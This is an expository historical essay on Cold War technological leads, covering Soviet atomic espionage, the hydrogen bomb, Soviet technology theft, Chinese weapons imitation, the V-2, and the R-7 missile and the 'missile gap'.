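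Even the whole American atomic stock might not have been enough against the Soviet Union. When Japan surrendered in 1945, it was already blockaded, nearly defeated and facing a second invader. The Soviet Union had the strongest army in the world, within reach of the Atlantic coast. Its factories were spread over a huge area, and an attack that used up the stock would have left the United States without bombs for further threats. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the navy's chief, doubted in 1948 that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences. B-29 losses over Korea partly support his view, but those came in daylight, and Soviet night defences in 1948 were weak.

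The United States therefore had the means to build a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but did not have one ready to use. Building it would have meant keeping a country that wanted peace on a war footing against a recent ally. A war in 1948 would probably have ended in Soviet defeat after some years, with Western Europe occupied and millions dead. That is a large military advantage, but no American leader could have called the result world domination, and few would have wanted it.

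### Does nuclear superiority help a state to coerce?

Political scientists have since tested whether the American experience of 1945–49 was typical. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time and threats by other states about a third. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. They argue that this is because the bomb is a poor tool for seizing something, such as a city, and because using it over a limited dispute would harm the user's own interests so much that the threat is hard to believe.

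Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue. In the 20 crises between nuclear states that he studied, the state with more warheads won a little over half the time and the one with fewer about a sixth of the time. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risk, so its opponent backs down first.

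Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, while Kroenig counts a crisis as won even if the winner was defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may miss cases in which a weaker state gave way before anyone made a threat. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side, and many involve the United States, which also had other advantages. His sample also excludes the American monopoly, because both states in every pair had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is therefore more relevant to 1945–49, and it fits the record at London and the United Nations.

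Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019) examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, using the conflicts of Iraq, Egypt and China with nuclear opponents and the Soviet–American tensions of 1946–48. Avey finds that the weaker side takes the bomb seriously and limits its aims and methods so that using the bomb would not be worthwhile for its opponent. The Soviet decision to block the roads to Berlin but leave the air routes open fits that pattern well. Avey also argues that a state with strong conventional forces is less able to limit the danger in this way, because a war with it would threaten its nuclear opponent too much. This may be why the Soviet–American dispute never became a war.

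### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led the United States to seek a new lead. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, dates Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb to 31 January 1950. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which can release hundreds of times more energy. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, had a yield equal to about ten million tons of TNT, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

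The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about 20 months, measured between two-stage bombs that an aircraft could carry. The United States tested such a design in March 1954, and the Soviet Union dropped one from an aircraft in November 1955. Measured between first tests, the lead was nine months or three years, depending on whether the Soviet device of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb. That device was small enough for a bomber, but its yield was only about 0.4 megatons, less than that of the largest American fission bomb. The device the United States tested in 1952 weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration plant, too much for any aircraft to carry.

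The new bombs increased the total explosive force of the American arsenal about fortyfold within that time, from 73 megatons in 1953 to 2,880 in 1955 by the Department of Energy's figures, while the number of weapons only doubled. The lead does not appear to have decided anything. The main crisis of those months was with China, which began shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan in September 1954. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets, and in April China offered to negotiate.

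China had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could have made the same threat with fission bombs. The Soviet Union's reluctance to support China may also have mattered, and the dispute resumed in 1958. In January 1955, during the crisis, China's leaders decided to build their own bomb.

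## Stolen atomic designs: how much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly on 29 August 1949 by testing a bomb closely modelled on the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet spies had obtained that design four years earlier. The design was only one part of the work, although many Americans concluded that the spies had given Stalin the bomb. The Soviet project took four years from Stalin's order for a crash programme, while the Americans, who had nothing to copy, took about three and a half. For most of those four years, the Soviet Union was short of uranium and of the plants that could turn it into plutonium.

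### What the spies passed on

The Soviet Union first heard of an Anglo-American bomb in September 1941, according to OSTI, the publishing office of the US Department of Energy. The following month John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on a secret British report concluding that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow did nothing with it because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, thought the information so good that it might be a trap, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, read the British report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it.

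The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a communist refugee from Germany. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him for the British bomb project in the summer of 1941. Fuchs later went to the United States with the British team. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a January 1944 report in which Soviet intelligence praised his calculations on the uranium bomb. He moved to Los Alamos later that year.

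The Americans had just found that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. Some plutonium atoms split by themselves and give off neutrons, which would start the chain reaction while the pieces were still coming together, so the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. Plutonium needed implosion, the inward squeeze that the Nagasaki bomb used. Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to test, learned this from Fuchs and separately from Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos.

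In 1945 Fuchs also described the plutonium bomb. A third source, the army machinist David Greenglass, supplied a hand-drawn sketch and notes on implosion in mid-1945, according to the journalist Sarah Pruitt. Soviet agents reported the American test in advance, but they gave the date as 10 July instead of 16 July and predicted about a quarter of its actual force.

Michael Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Soviet intelligence gathered about 1,000 pages of useful material from the American project. He said that none of it gave the scale of anything, so the Soviets did not know how large the factories had to be. His claim about scale seems right for the factories but too strong for the bomb, since Fuchs confessed in 1950 that he had handed over a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions.

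### What the United States gave away

The United States itself published a good deal about its bomb project. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves had allowed only facts that a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. Soviet planners could still learn from the Smyth Report which kinds of plant the Americans had built and in what order the processes ran. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it widely, whereas few people could see the stolen papers.

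The bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb would work. The Americans had been spending money without that assurance until about 1943.

In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had asked for another 400 people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. The news from Hiroshima changed Stalin's priorities, and on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee under Beria and made the bomb the state's first priority. By then the Soviet Union had held stolen atomic papers for nearly four years and had built very little with them.

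### A check on its own scientists

Beria did not trust spies or scientists, so he used each to test the other. Only Kurchatov, the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could read the stolen papers, and they had to sign a promise not to share the contents. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check the results, and kept a group of German specialists working separately in case the Soviet scientists failed.

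Kurchatov told a senior official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and let the project skip much laborious work, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He could not tell his staff about this source. When a team brought him several possible approaches, he could steer it towards the one he knew had worked in America, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many Soviet physicists learned the truth only in the late 1980s. When former intelligence officers then claimed the credit, the scientists published the secret record. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that they admitted the stolen papers had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that they had still had to answer many questions themselves.

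This mistrust helps to explain why the first Soviet bomb was a copy. Yulii Khariton, who directed its design, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and chose the design they had information about. Everyone involved expected punishment if the test failed. After it succeeded, Beria asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether the explosion looked like what he had seen then.

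### Which steps the papers shortened

Making an atomic bomb involves several kinds of work, and the stolen papers helped with some of them much more than others.

| Step | What the stolen papers supplied | What the Soviet Union still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Confirmation that a few kilograms would be enough | Little, since two Soviet physicists had calculated 10 kilograms in 1941 |
| Uranium | Almost nothing | Find the ore, mine it and refine it |
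| Reactors | Confirmation that uranium and graphite would make plutonium | Produce very pure materials and keep a large reactor running |
| Plutonium separation | An outline of the process | Build and operate a plant that handled intensely radioactive fuel |
| Design | The need for implosion and a description of a working bomb | Make the explosives and the core to fine tolerances |
| Testing | The expected results of the American test | Explode a bomb of its own |
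| Production | Very little | Make more bombs, since the test used up the only one |

The stolen papers saved the most time on design, but the hardest part at the start was getting uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union knew of some deposits in Central Asia but had not developed them. Groves had bought up about 97 per cent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that they were about to hand over to the Soviets.

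Khariton and a colleague found another 100 tons of material, containing about 85 tons of uranium, hidden in a German town and shipped it home. This was enough for the small experimental reactor that Kurchatov started in December 1946, but not for the first production reactor, which needed about 150 tons. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the find saved a year on the experimental reactor. Some historians estimate that all the spies together also saved a year.

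Most of the uranium for the early project came from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, where prospectors found large deposits in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, about 200,000 were building, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants. The New York Review of Books reports that some of the miners in Central Asia were prisoners, few of whom were ever freed.

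The production reactor then determined the schedule. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for every megawatt of heat. At its planned 100 megawatts, the Soviet reactor would have needed about two months to make the six kilograms in a Nagasaki-type core. It started up in June 1948 but soon developed faults and was shut down for repairs. Holloway recalled a shutdown of a year, but it was probably shorter, because a year is hard to fit in before the test in August 1949. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date. The test that shocked the Americans came about two years after Kurchatov's original date.

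### How much time the theft saved

Most estimates of the time saved fall between six months and two years. Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved months or even years. *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, calls two years conservative. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have managed without spies "in not much longer", because so much was public. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, Fuchs's biographer Frank Close judged that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project. That could be true even if the time saved was short, since a project can follow a stolen design and still spend most of its time on other work.

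The time saved depends on how the steps fit together. A plutonium bomb needs both a core and a working design, so:

date of first bomb = date of enough plutonium or date of a working design, whichever is later

A stolen design saves time only if the project would otherwise have had plutonium and no way to use it, as the Soviet Union probably would have. The Americans learned from their first reactor-made samples in 1944 that plutonium needed an implosion bomb, and they tested one about a year later. Soviet scientists had no such samples until their own reactors produced tiny amounts in 1947 and larger ones in late 1948. If they had then needed a year or two to develop implosion, their first bomb would have come in 1950 or 1951.

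The other route was a gun-type bomb, which needs highly enriched uranium. Soviet enrichment plants produced none until 1951, when a simple uranium bomb became possible. These dates suggest that the stolen design saved one to two years. The true figure could be higher, because stolen papers also helped with the reactors and with enrichment, and every step would have taken longer without them. The claim that spies gave Stalin the bomb would require a saving of roughly ten years, which is very unlikely.

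Saving even a year or two could have mattered. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviet test seems to have been a major motive for North Korea's attack in June 1950, although nobody can be sure without the North Korean archives. Without the theft, the United States would still have been the only atomic power when Stalin decided whether to approve that war.

### Why American forecasts failed

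American officials tried to predict when the US atomic monopoly would end. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, which ranged from two years to never.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
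| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Gordin finds that people with the most secret information tended to predict the longest wait for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew that he secretly controlled nearly all the known uranium, and as an engineer he knew how hard the factories had been to build. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted six years later that this was a bad guess. People outside the project knew less about the obstacles. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them just as capable.

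People who knew more secrets did not always make worse forecasts. Bethe knew a great deal from leading the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and his forecast of five years was among the better ones. Vandenberg knew little, and his forecast was too short. Access to secrets probably distorted the forecasts less than each person's view of which part of building a bomb was hard. Groves thought the hard part was industry, while Bethe and his colleagues knew the physics was not a serious obstacle.

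Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, but he wrongly assumed that a ruined country could not make the sacrifices needed to overcome it. Stalin could put mining and construction ahead of feeding and housing his people, move whole factories from the parts of Europe he occupied, and use forced labour. He could not speed up the physics in the same way, which is why Gordin thinks the physicists' predictions came closest partly by luck.

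Forecasters also failed to account for Soviet spying. Most did not know about the leaks, and Groves, who knew the most, seems to have ignored them. Forecasters assumed that uranium was rare, because few people had looked for it before the war, and they did not know when the Soviet project had begun. Their forecasts also reflected institutional interests. The air force, which would deliver any atomic attack, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy expected it late.

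Few forecasters specified whether they meant a reactor, a test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America. This vagueness let "five years" away remain the popular forecast from 1945 to 1949. The people who gave that number had different and sometimes contradictory reasons for it, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

### The stolen hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also passed on American work on the hydrogen bomb, but it helped the Soviet Union little. In 1948 he supplied an account of the "classical Super", a design that physicists had discussed at a Los Alamos conference in 1946. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and gave the stolen material only to the one led by Yakov Zeldovich. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in the other group, thought of placing fusion fuel and uranium in alternating layers. His design became the device the Soviet Union tested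 in August 1953.

The classical Super, an early American hydrogen bomb design, never worked. American calculations had shown by 1950 that its fusion reaction would die out, but by then Fuchs was under arrest and could not pass this on. The theft may even have delayed the Soviet program by keeping some of its best physicists on a design that could not work.

The two-stage design that did work came from Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues. Holloway's evidence is a November 1955 letter in which Kurchatov, Khariton and others told the Soviet leadership they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought they probably did, judging by the size of their explosions. Soviet aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the American tests of 1954. Here too, the most useful thing the Soviets learned from the Americans was that the problem could be solved, since those tests had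 shown that very powerful hydrogen bombs were possible.

### Stealing on an industrial scale

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was stealing and buying Western technology for almost its whole arms industry. The fullest public account is the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote it. When Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent a copy to a correspondent, he hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that its "graphics and style" might look familiar.

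The report draws on Soviet records of a programme that collected about 100,000 documents and up to 10,000 pieces of equipment a year. In the early 1980s, the programme helped more than 5,000 military research projects each year. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years and the equivalent of $55 million.

The radar was an exceptional case. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), only 27 per cent of the projects, or about 1,350 a year, skipped or shortened a stage of research. In another 66 per cent, Western material raised the technical level of work already under way. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, said that the Soviets were advancing their programmes "by several years". But the report itself states that the time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same, so Western material improved the weapons without making them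 arrive sooner.

These figures may be too high. The report acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings, and the Pentagon published it to win support for tighter export controls. Because the Pentagon had no reason to play down the benefits of theft, the report is more convincing where it describes their limits.

Microelectronics shows those limits. Soviet engineers copied American chips so closely that their version of one Intel processor kept Intel's part number. Even so, the Western lead shrank only from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six in 1985. The report attributed most of that gain to more than 2,500 pieces of production machinery that the Soviets had bought, often through smugglers and front companies. Copying one of the newest chips meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and then mastering the steps used to make it. The report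 predicted that the gap would widen again. It identified the Soviet weaknesses as design, testing and preparing devices for mass production, rather than basic science.

A copier also starts from a product its rival has already finished, so it completes the copy as the rival is moving on to the next product. According to the report, Soviet industry had to follow the direction the West chose. A state can stay close behind its rival by copying, but it can hardly take the lead that way.

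### Are weapons now harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become much harder since the early twentieth century. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, and within about three years Germany had a comparable one in service. China took about twelve years to field a stealth fighter after the American F-22 entered service in 2005, and Gilli and Gilli doubt that it matches the F-22. China had money, access to world markets and stolen American data, so they argue that it should have caught up if theft and globalisation made doing so easy.

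They attribute the difficulty to complexity. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines of software. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a rate they cite in War on the Rocks, five million lines would contain about 30,000 defects, any of which might matter. Finding them takes years of testing by experienced people, and a stolen blueprint does not include that experience. Engines are another obstacle. *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, and describes persistent trouble with the engines of China's J-15 naval fighter. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1940s with the alloy in the British jet engines it had bought.

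The political scientist Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), objects that Gilli and Gilli leave out export controls, patents and the arms trade. If China lacks good engines partly because other countries may not sell them, the barrier is legal as well as technical. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with 1906. But controls matter only because China could not easily make the engines itself, which is what they claim.

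*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the Pentagon, credits China's policy of absorbing foreign technology with much of what its armed forces now have. *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters*, in The National Interest, adds that Chinese aircraft can be useful without equalling American ones, because China wants them to work with its other forces. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, goes further and claims that China has drawn level with the West, citing Pakistan's reported successes against Indian aircraft in May 2025 using Chinese fighters and missiles.

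One short air battle between other countries is weak evidence about a war with the United States. China has certainly advanced since 2019, though, and Gilli and Gilli's evidence explains only why it had not caught up by then. Their strongest point is that a thief needs laboratories, skilled workers and factories nearly as good as its victim's before it can benefit from theft, and a state that has built those is close to designing its own weapons. The Soviet Union could use Fuchs's papers in 1945 because it already had physicists who could have done much of the work without them. A thief needs much less of this when the stolen thing can be used as it is, as a list of cipher settings can or a trained AI model might be.

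## Long-range missiles: the Soviet lead of 1957 and the American response

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but in 1957 it was the first to fly a missile that could carry one to another continent. By 1961 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Both countries had learned rocketry partly from Germany, whose earlier V-2 missile no rival could match or stop.

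### The V-2

The German army developed the V-2 as long-range artillery. Kloeppel (1997), in *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II*, traces its specifications to General Walter Dornberger, who had worked on the gun that shelled Paris from 70 miles away in the First World War. Dornberger wanted a rocket with a hundred times the gun's explosive and twice its range, accurate to about half a mile at 200 miles. Engineers under Wernher von Braun met the requirements for explosive and range. The rocket was 46 feet tall and burned alcohol with liquid oxygen for about a minute. It climbed at least 50 miles and hit the ground faster than sound about five minutes after launch.

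The Allies could not stop V-2s in flight, apart from one that an American bomber gunner reportedly hit as it rose through his formation. British guns and fighters were shooting down 83 per cent of the slower V-1 flying bombs by September 1944. V-2 crews needed only a patch of flat ground and could leave soon after firing, so the Allies mostly attacked factories, storage sites and supply trains. Between August 1943 and March 1945 they dropped 120,000 tons of bombs on V-1 and V-2 targets without ending the German attacks.

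According to Kloeppel's figures, Germany launched about 3,170 V-2s from September 1944, including 1,610 at Antwerp and 1,359 at London. Their 2,150-pound warheads totalled about 3,400 tons, less than 3 per cent of the tonnage the Allies dropped to stop the V-weapons. A few heavy bombers could have carried the same load, about 17 tons a day over some 200 days.

The rockets were also inaccurate. At operational range they could reliably hit only a circle about nine miles across, so Germany aimed them at cities. It fired 11 at the captured Rhine bridge at Remagen and all missed, one falling 40 miles short. The Germans could not correct their aim properly because they could seldom fly reconnaissance over England and the British controlled the German agents there.

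Estimates of the number of people killed by V-weapons vary. Wikipedia (2015), citing a BBC documentary, gives 9,000 for the V-2 alone, while Kloeppel gives almost 9,000 for the V-1 and V-2 together. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons* puts the combined toll above 15,000. Even if the V-2 killed 9,000 people, it killed fewer than three per rocket. About 12,000 forced labourers and prisoners died making it.

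Each V-2 cost about 121,000 Reichsmarks, compared with 5,000 for a V-1. British analysts found that the Heinkel 111, a bomber already in service in 1940, could deliver more explosives, more accurately and at lower cost, though it was easier to shoot down. Kloeppel reports that the resources spent on making both V-weapons could have built 24,000 fighters. Those fighters might not have helped much, since Germany could not find enough trained pilots even for its jets.

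Some historians argue that an earlier V-2 could have changed the war. Kloeppel thinks it came too early, because a ballistic missile needed better guidance or an atomic warhead to be worth its cost. The explosive totals support his view. Germany's lead in ballistic missiles lasted about seven months in combat, until the country's defeat, and did not decide any campaign.

American, British and Soviet teams raced to seize the factories and surviving missiles. Von Braun and many of his colleagues went to the United States, where they worked on army missiles and later on the space programme. The Soviet Union took missiles, equipment and 400 German scientists and technicians, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of CIA studies and documents. The Germans helped most in the early years. The Soviet designer Sergei Korolev led the work on the missile that flew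 in 1957.

### The R-7 and Sputnik

Korolev's R-7 was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. On its first launch, on 15 May 1957, it flew well for 70 seconds before leaving its planned course, according to Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*. In August an R-7 flew 6,000 kilometres from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, and on 26 August the Soviet Union announced the success. Another R-7 put the satellite Sputnik into orbit on 4 October.

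Soviet engineers designed the R-7 when their nuclear warheads were still very heavy. It weighed about 500,000 pounds at launch and had a thrust of about a million pounds. Its power made it an excellent space rocket, but its size and propellant made it a poor weapon. Its liquid oxygen boils at about minus 183 degrees Celsius, so crews could not keep the missile fuelled for long. The Federation of American Scientists gives a reaction time of about ten hours, while Wikiwand's *R-7 Semyorka* gives 20 hours of preparation and a limit of 24 hours on alert.

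The launch sites were also large, exposed and impossible to hide from aerial cameras. An American ICBM needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, and a bomber based in Europe needed a few hours. An R-7 crew that started preparing its missile when warned of an attack would probably have lost it before launch. The missile therefore made most sense as a first-strike weapon, but the Soviet Union had far too few to disarm the United States.

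The Soviet armed forces at first planned 50 launch pads for the R-7. They built four at Plesetsk, in the northern forest, and used two more at the test range in Kazakhstan. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the first Plesetsk pad required moving 800,000 fewer tons of earth than the one at the test range. American analysts later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few R-7s and concentrate on a smaller successor.

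That successor, the R-16, used fuel that crews could store in the missile. In October 1960 a prototype exploded on the pad, killing many people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Test flights began in February 1961, and the first R-16 regiment went on alert late that year. Until then, the Soviet Union could threaten America with only a handful of ICBMs, all of them R-7s.

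### The missile gap

American intelligence did not know this. After Sputnik, analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, and the supposed American shortfall became known as the missile gap. In late 1957 the United States expected to have only 24 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, in 1960 and 65 in 1961.

The table compares the main estimates with a later CIA count based on much better evidence. The first row comes from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the last estimate from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the rest from Bird and Bird.

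| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers expected in mid-1961 | Expected in mid-1963 | US Air Force's figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | About 50 (army and navy) to 200 (air force) | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | 75–125 | About 250 |
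| Later count | 4 | 91 | |

The figure of 500 had little evidence behind it. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces it to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. In July 1955 American officers saw 28 heavy bombers fly over Moscow, and air force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. They eventually predicted a force of 500 or more. CIA economists then studied the numbers on the bombers' tails and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. According to Kaplan, air force analysts dropped the bomber forecast but applied the same number to missiles.

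The analysts knew a good deal about the R-7 because they could track its test flights, but its production and deployment were much harder to judge. In 1959 an outside panel that had expected 30 to 40 test launches by July found that there had been only 25 by late August, and concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find such a workforce.

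Air force intelligence replied that American spy planes had not yet covered most of the Soviet Union. This was true, so the lack of evidence proved little. But, as with the forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, the estimates also matched each service's interests. The air force's were the highest, and those of the army and navy, which competed with it for money, were the lowest. British analysts had much the same evidence but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions.

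The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error. In November 1958 he gave the western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin. On 5 February 1959, before the deadline passed, he declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted the claim about production as fact. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), Horelick and Rush study the Soviet attempt to deceive the West in these years, and contrast Soviet leaders' threats with what they could have done.

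The claims worried Americans but did not win Khrushchev what he wanted in Berlin. The NATO countries refused his terms, and the deadline passed without action. He revived the demand in 1961. That August, East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving, but Western troops stayed in the city.

By then the deception was failing. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended U-2 flights over Soviet territory. But in August the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told both governments that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites and that others were still under construction.

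In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop published the gist of the new estimate in *The Washington Post*. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by attacking first. These disclosures meant that Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet missile strength.

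### How the order reversed

The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, nearly four months after Sputnik. The Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958, 15 months after the R-7's successful test. But the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* dates the first operational Atlas to September 1959 and the R-7's first combat duty to January 1960. The Soviet Union therefore never had a lead in ICBMs ready for war.

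In 1961 the United States had 57 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 10, according to Shmoop's *Science & Technology in Cold War*, a popular study guide. The later CIA count is four Soviet launchers for mid-1961 and 38 for mid-1962. By October 1962 the United States had roughly 170 to 200 ICBMs, by most counts, and more than a hundred Polaris missiles on submarines. Its advantage in ICBMs alone was about five to one.

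Washington had begun Atlas and Polaris before Sputnik, but the Soviet launch brought more money and urgency. Bird and Bird report that the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It also sent Britain Thor missiles, which lacked the range to reach the Soviet Union from America. Thor crews could fire in about 15 minutes, but Weapons and Warfare's *The US ICBM Programme* notes that the missiles stood in the open at well-documented sites and stayed in service for only five years.

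Atlas shared some of the R-7's faults, including its use of liquid oxygen. The lasting American response was solid fuel, which does not have to be loaded before launch. The first submarine carrying Polaris, a solid-fuel missile, went on patrol in November 1960, and Soviet forces could not easily find it at sea. Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM kept in an underground silo, first went on alert in October 1962. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of them.

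The American response extended well beyond weapons. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress also raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, from $40 million to $134 million in a year. In 1958 the government also created the space agency NASA and a military research agency that later helped to build the forerunner of the internet.

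### Did the lead harm the Soviet Union?

There is a good case that the Soviet Union would have been better off without its demonstration of 1957. It alarmed a richer rival with a larger industrial base before the Soviet Union had a missile it could deploy in numbers. Khrushchev then made the alarm worse by claiming weapons he did not have. John Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960 and won very narrowly. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) blames the scare for patterns in the arms race that lasted through the Cold War.

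The United States would probably have overtaken the Soviet Union anyway. Before it had felt the full effect of Sputnik, it already planned to have 65 Atlas missiles in 1961, and it ended up with about that many. Sputnik had more influence on the size and speed of the later build-up, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the rivalry between the American armed services. Kennedy's government kept expanding the force after it learned that the missile gap did not exist.

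The Soviet Union also made gains. Sputnik convinced people around the world that a country many had thought backward could lead in science, and the R-7 carried the first person into space in 1961. Rockets derived from it still launch spacecraft. The prestige from these achievements lasted much longer than the fear of Soviet missiles and did not depend on how many R-7s were ready to fire.

The gain in deterrence was smaller. Even a few R-7s threatened some American cities, and a president could not be sure of destroying them all on the ground. American leaders may have been more cautious before 1961 because they believed the force was larger. But the Soviet Union also had bombers and, by September 1961, 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe. These gave the United States and its allies strong reasons not to attack, and there is little sign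 that Washington intended to, so it is hard to identify anything the R-7 prevented.

The early lead brought the Soviet Union scientific prestige, but Khrushchev probably harmed his country by claiming that its factories were mass-producing ICBMs. He could have enjoyed the prestige of Sputnik without making that claim. It persuaded the Americans to build missiles to counter a force that did not exist, and they were able to build them faster than the Soviets could.

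### The missiles in Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba. American aircraft photographed them in October, and he withdrew them after a crisis that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. A common explanation is that he wanted to correct the imbalance in missiles. Langer, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Khrushchev acted to even the odds. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks the shipment upset the strategic balance.

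This explanation is plausible because the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America from home but hundreds that could do so from Cuba. It planned about 40 launchers on the island, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles it could fire at the United States, much sooner than if it had waited for the R-16. The timing also fits, because Khrushchev made the decision in the spring of 1962, a few months after the Americans had shown publicly that they knew he was behind.

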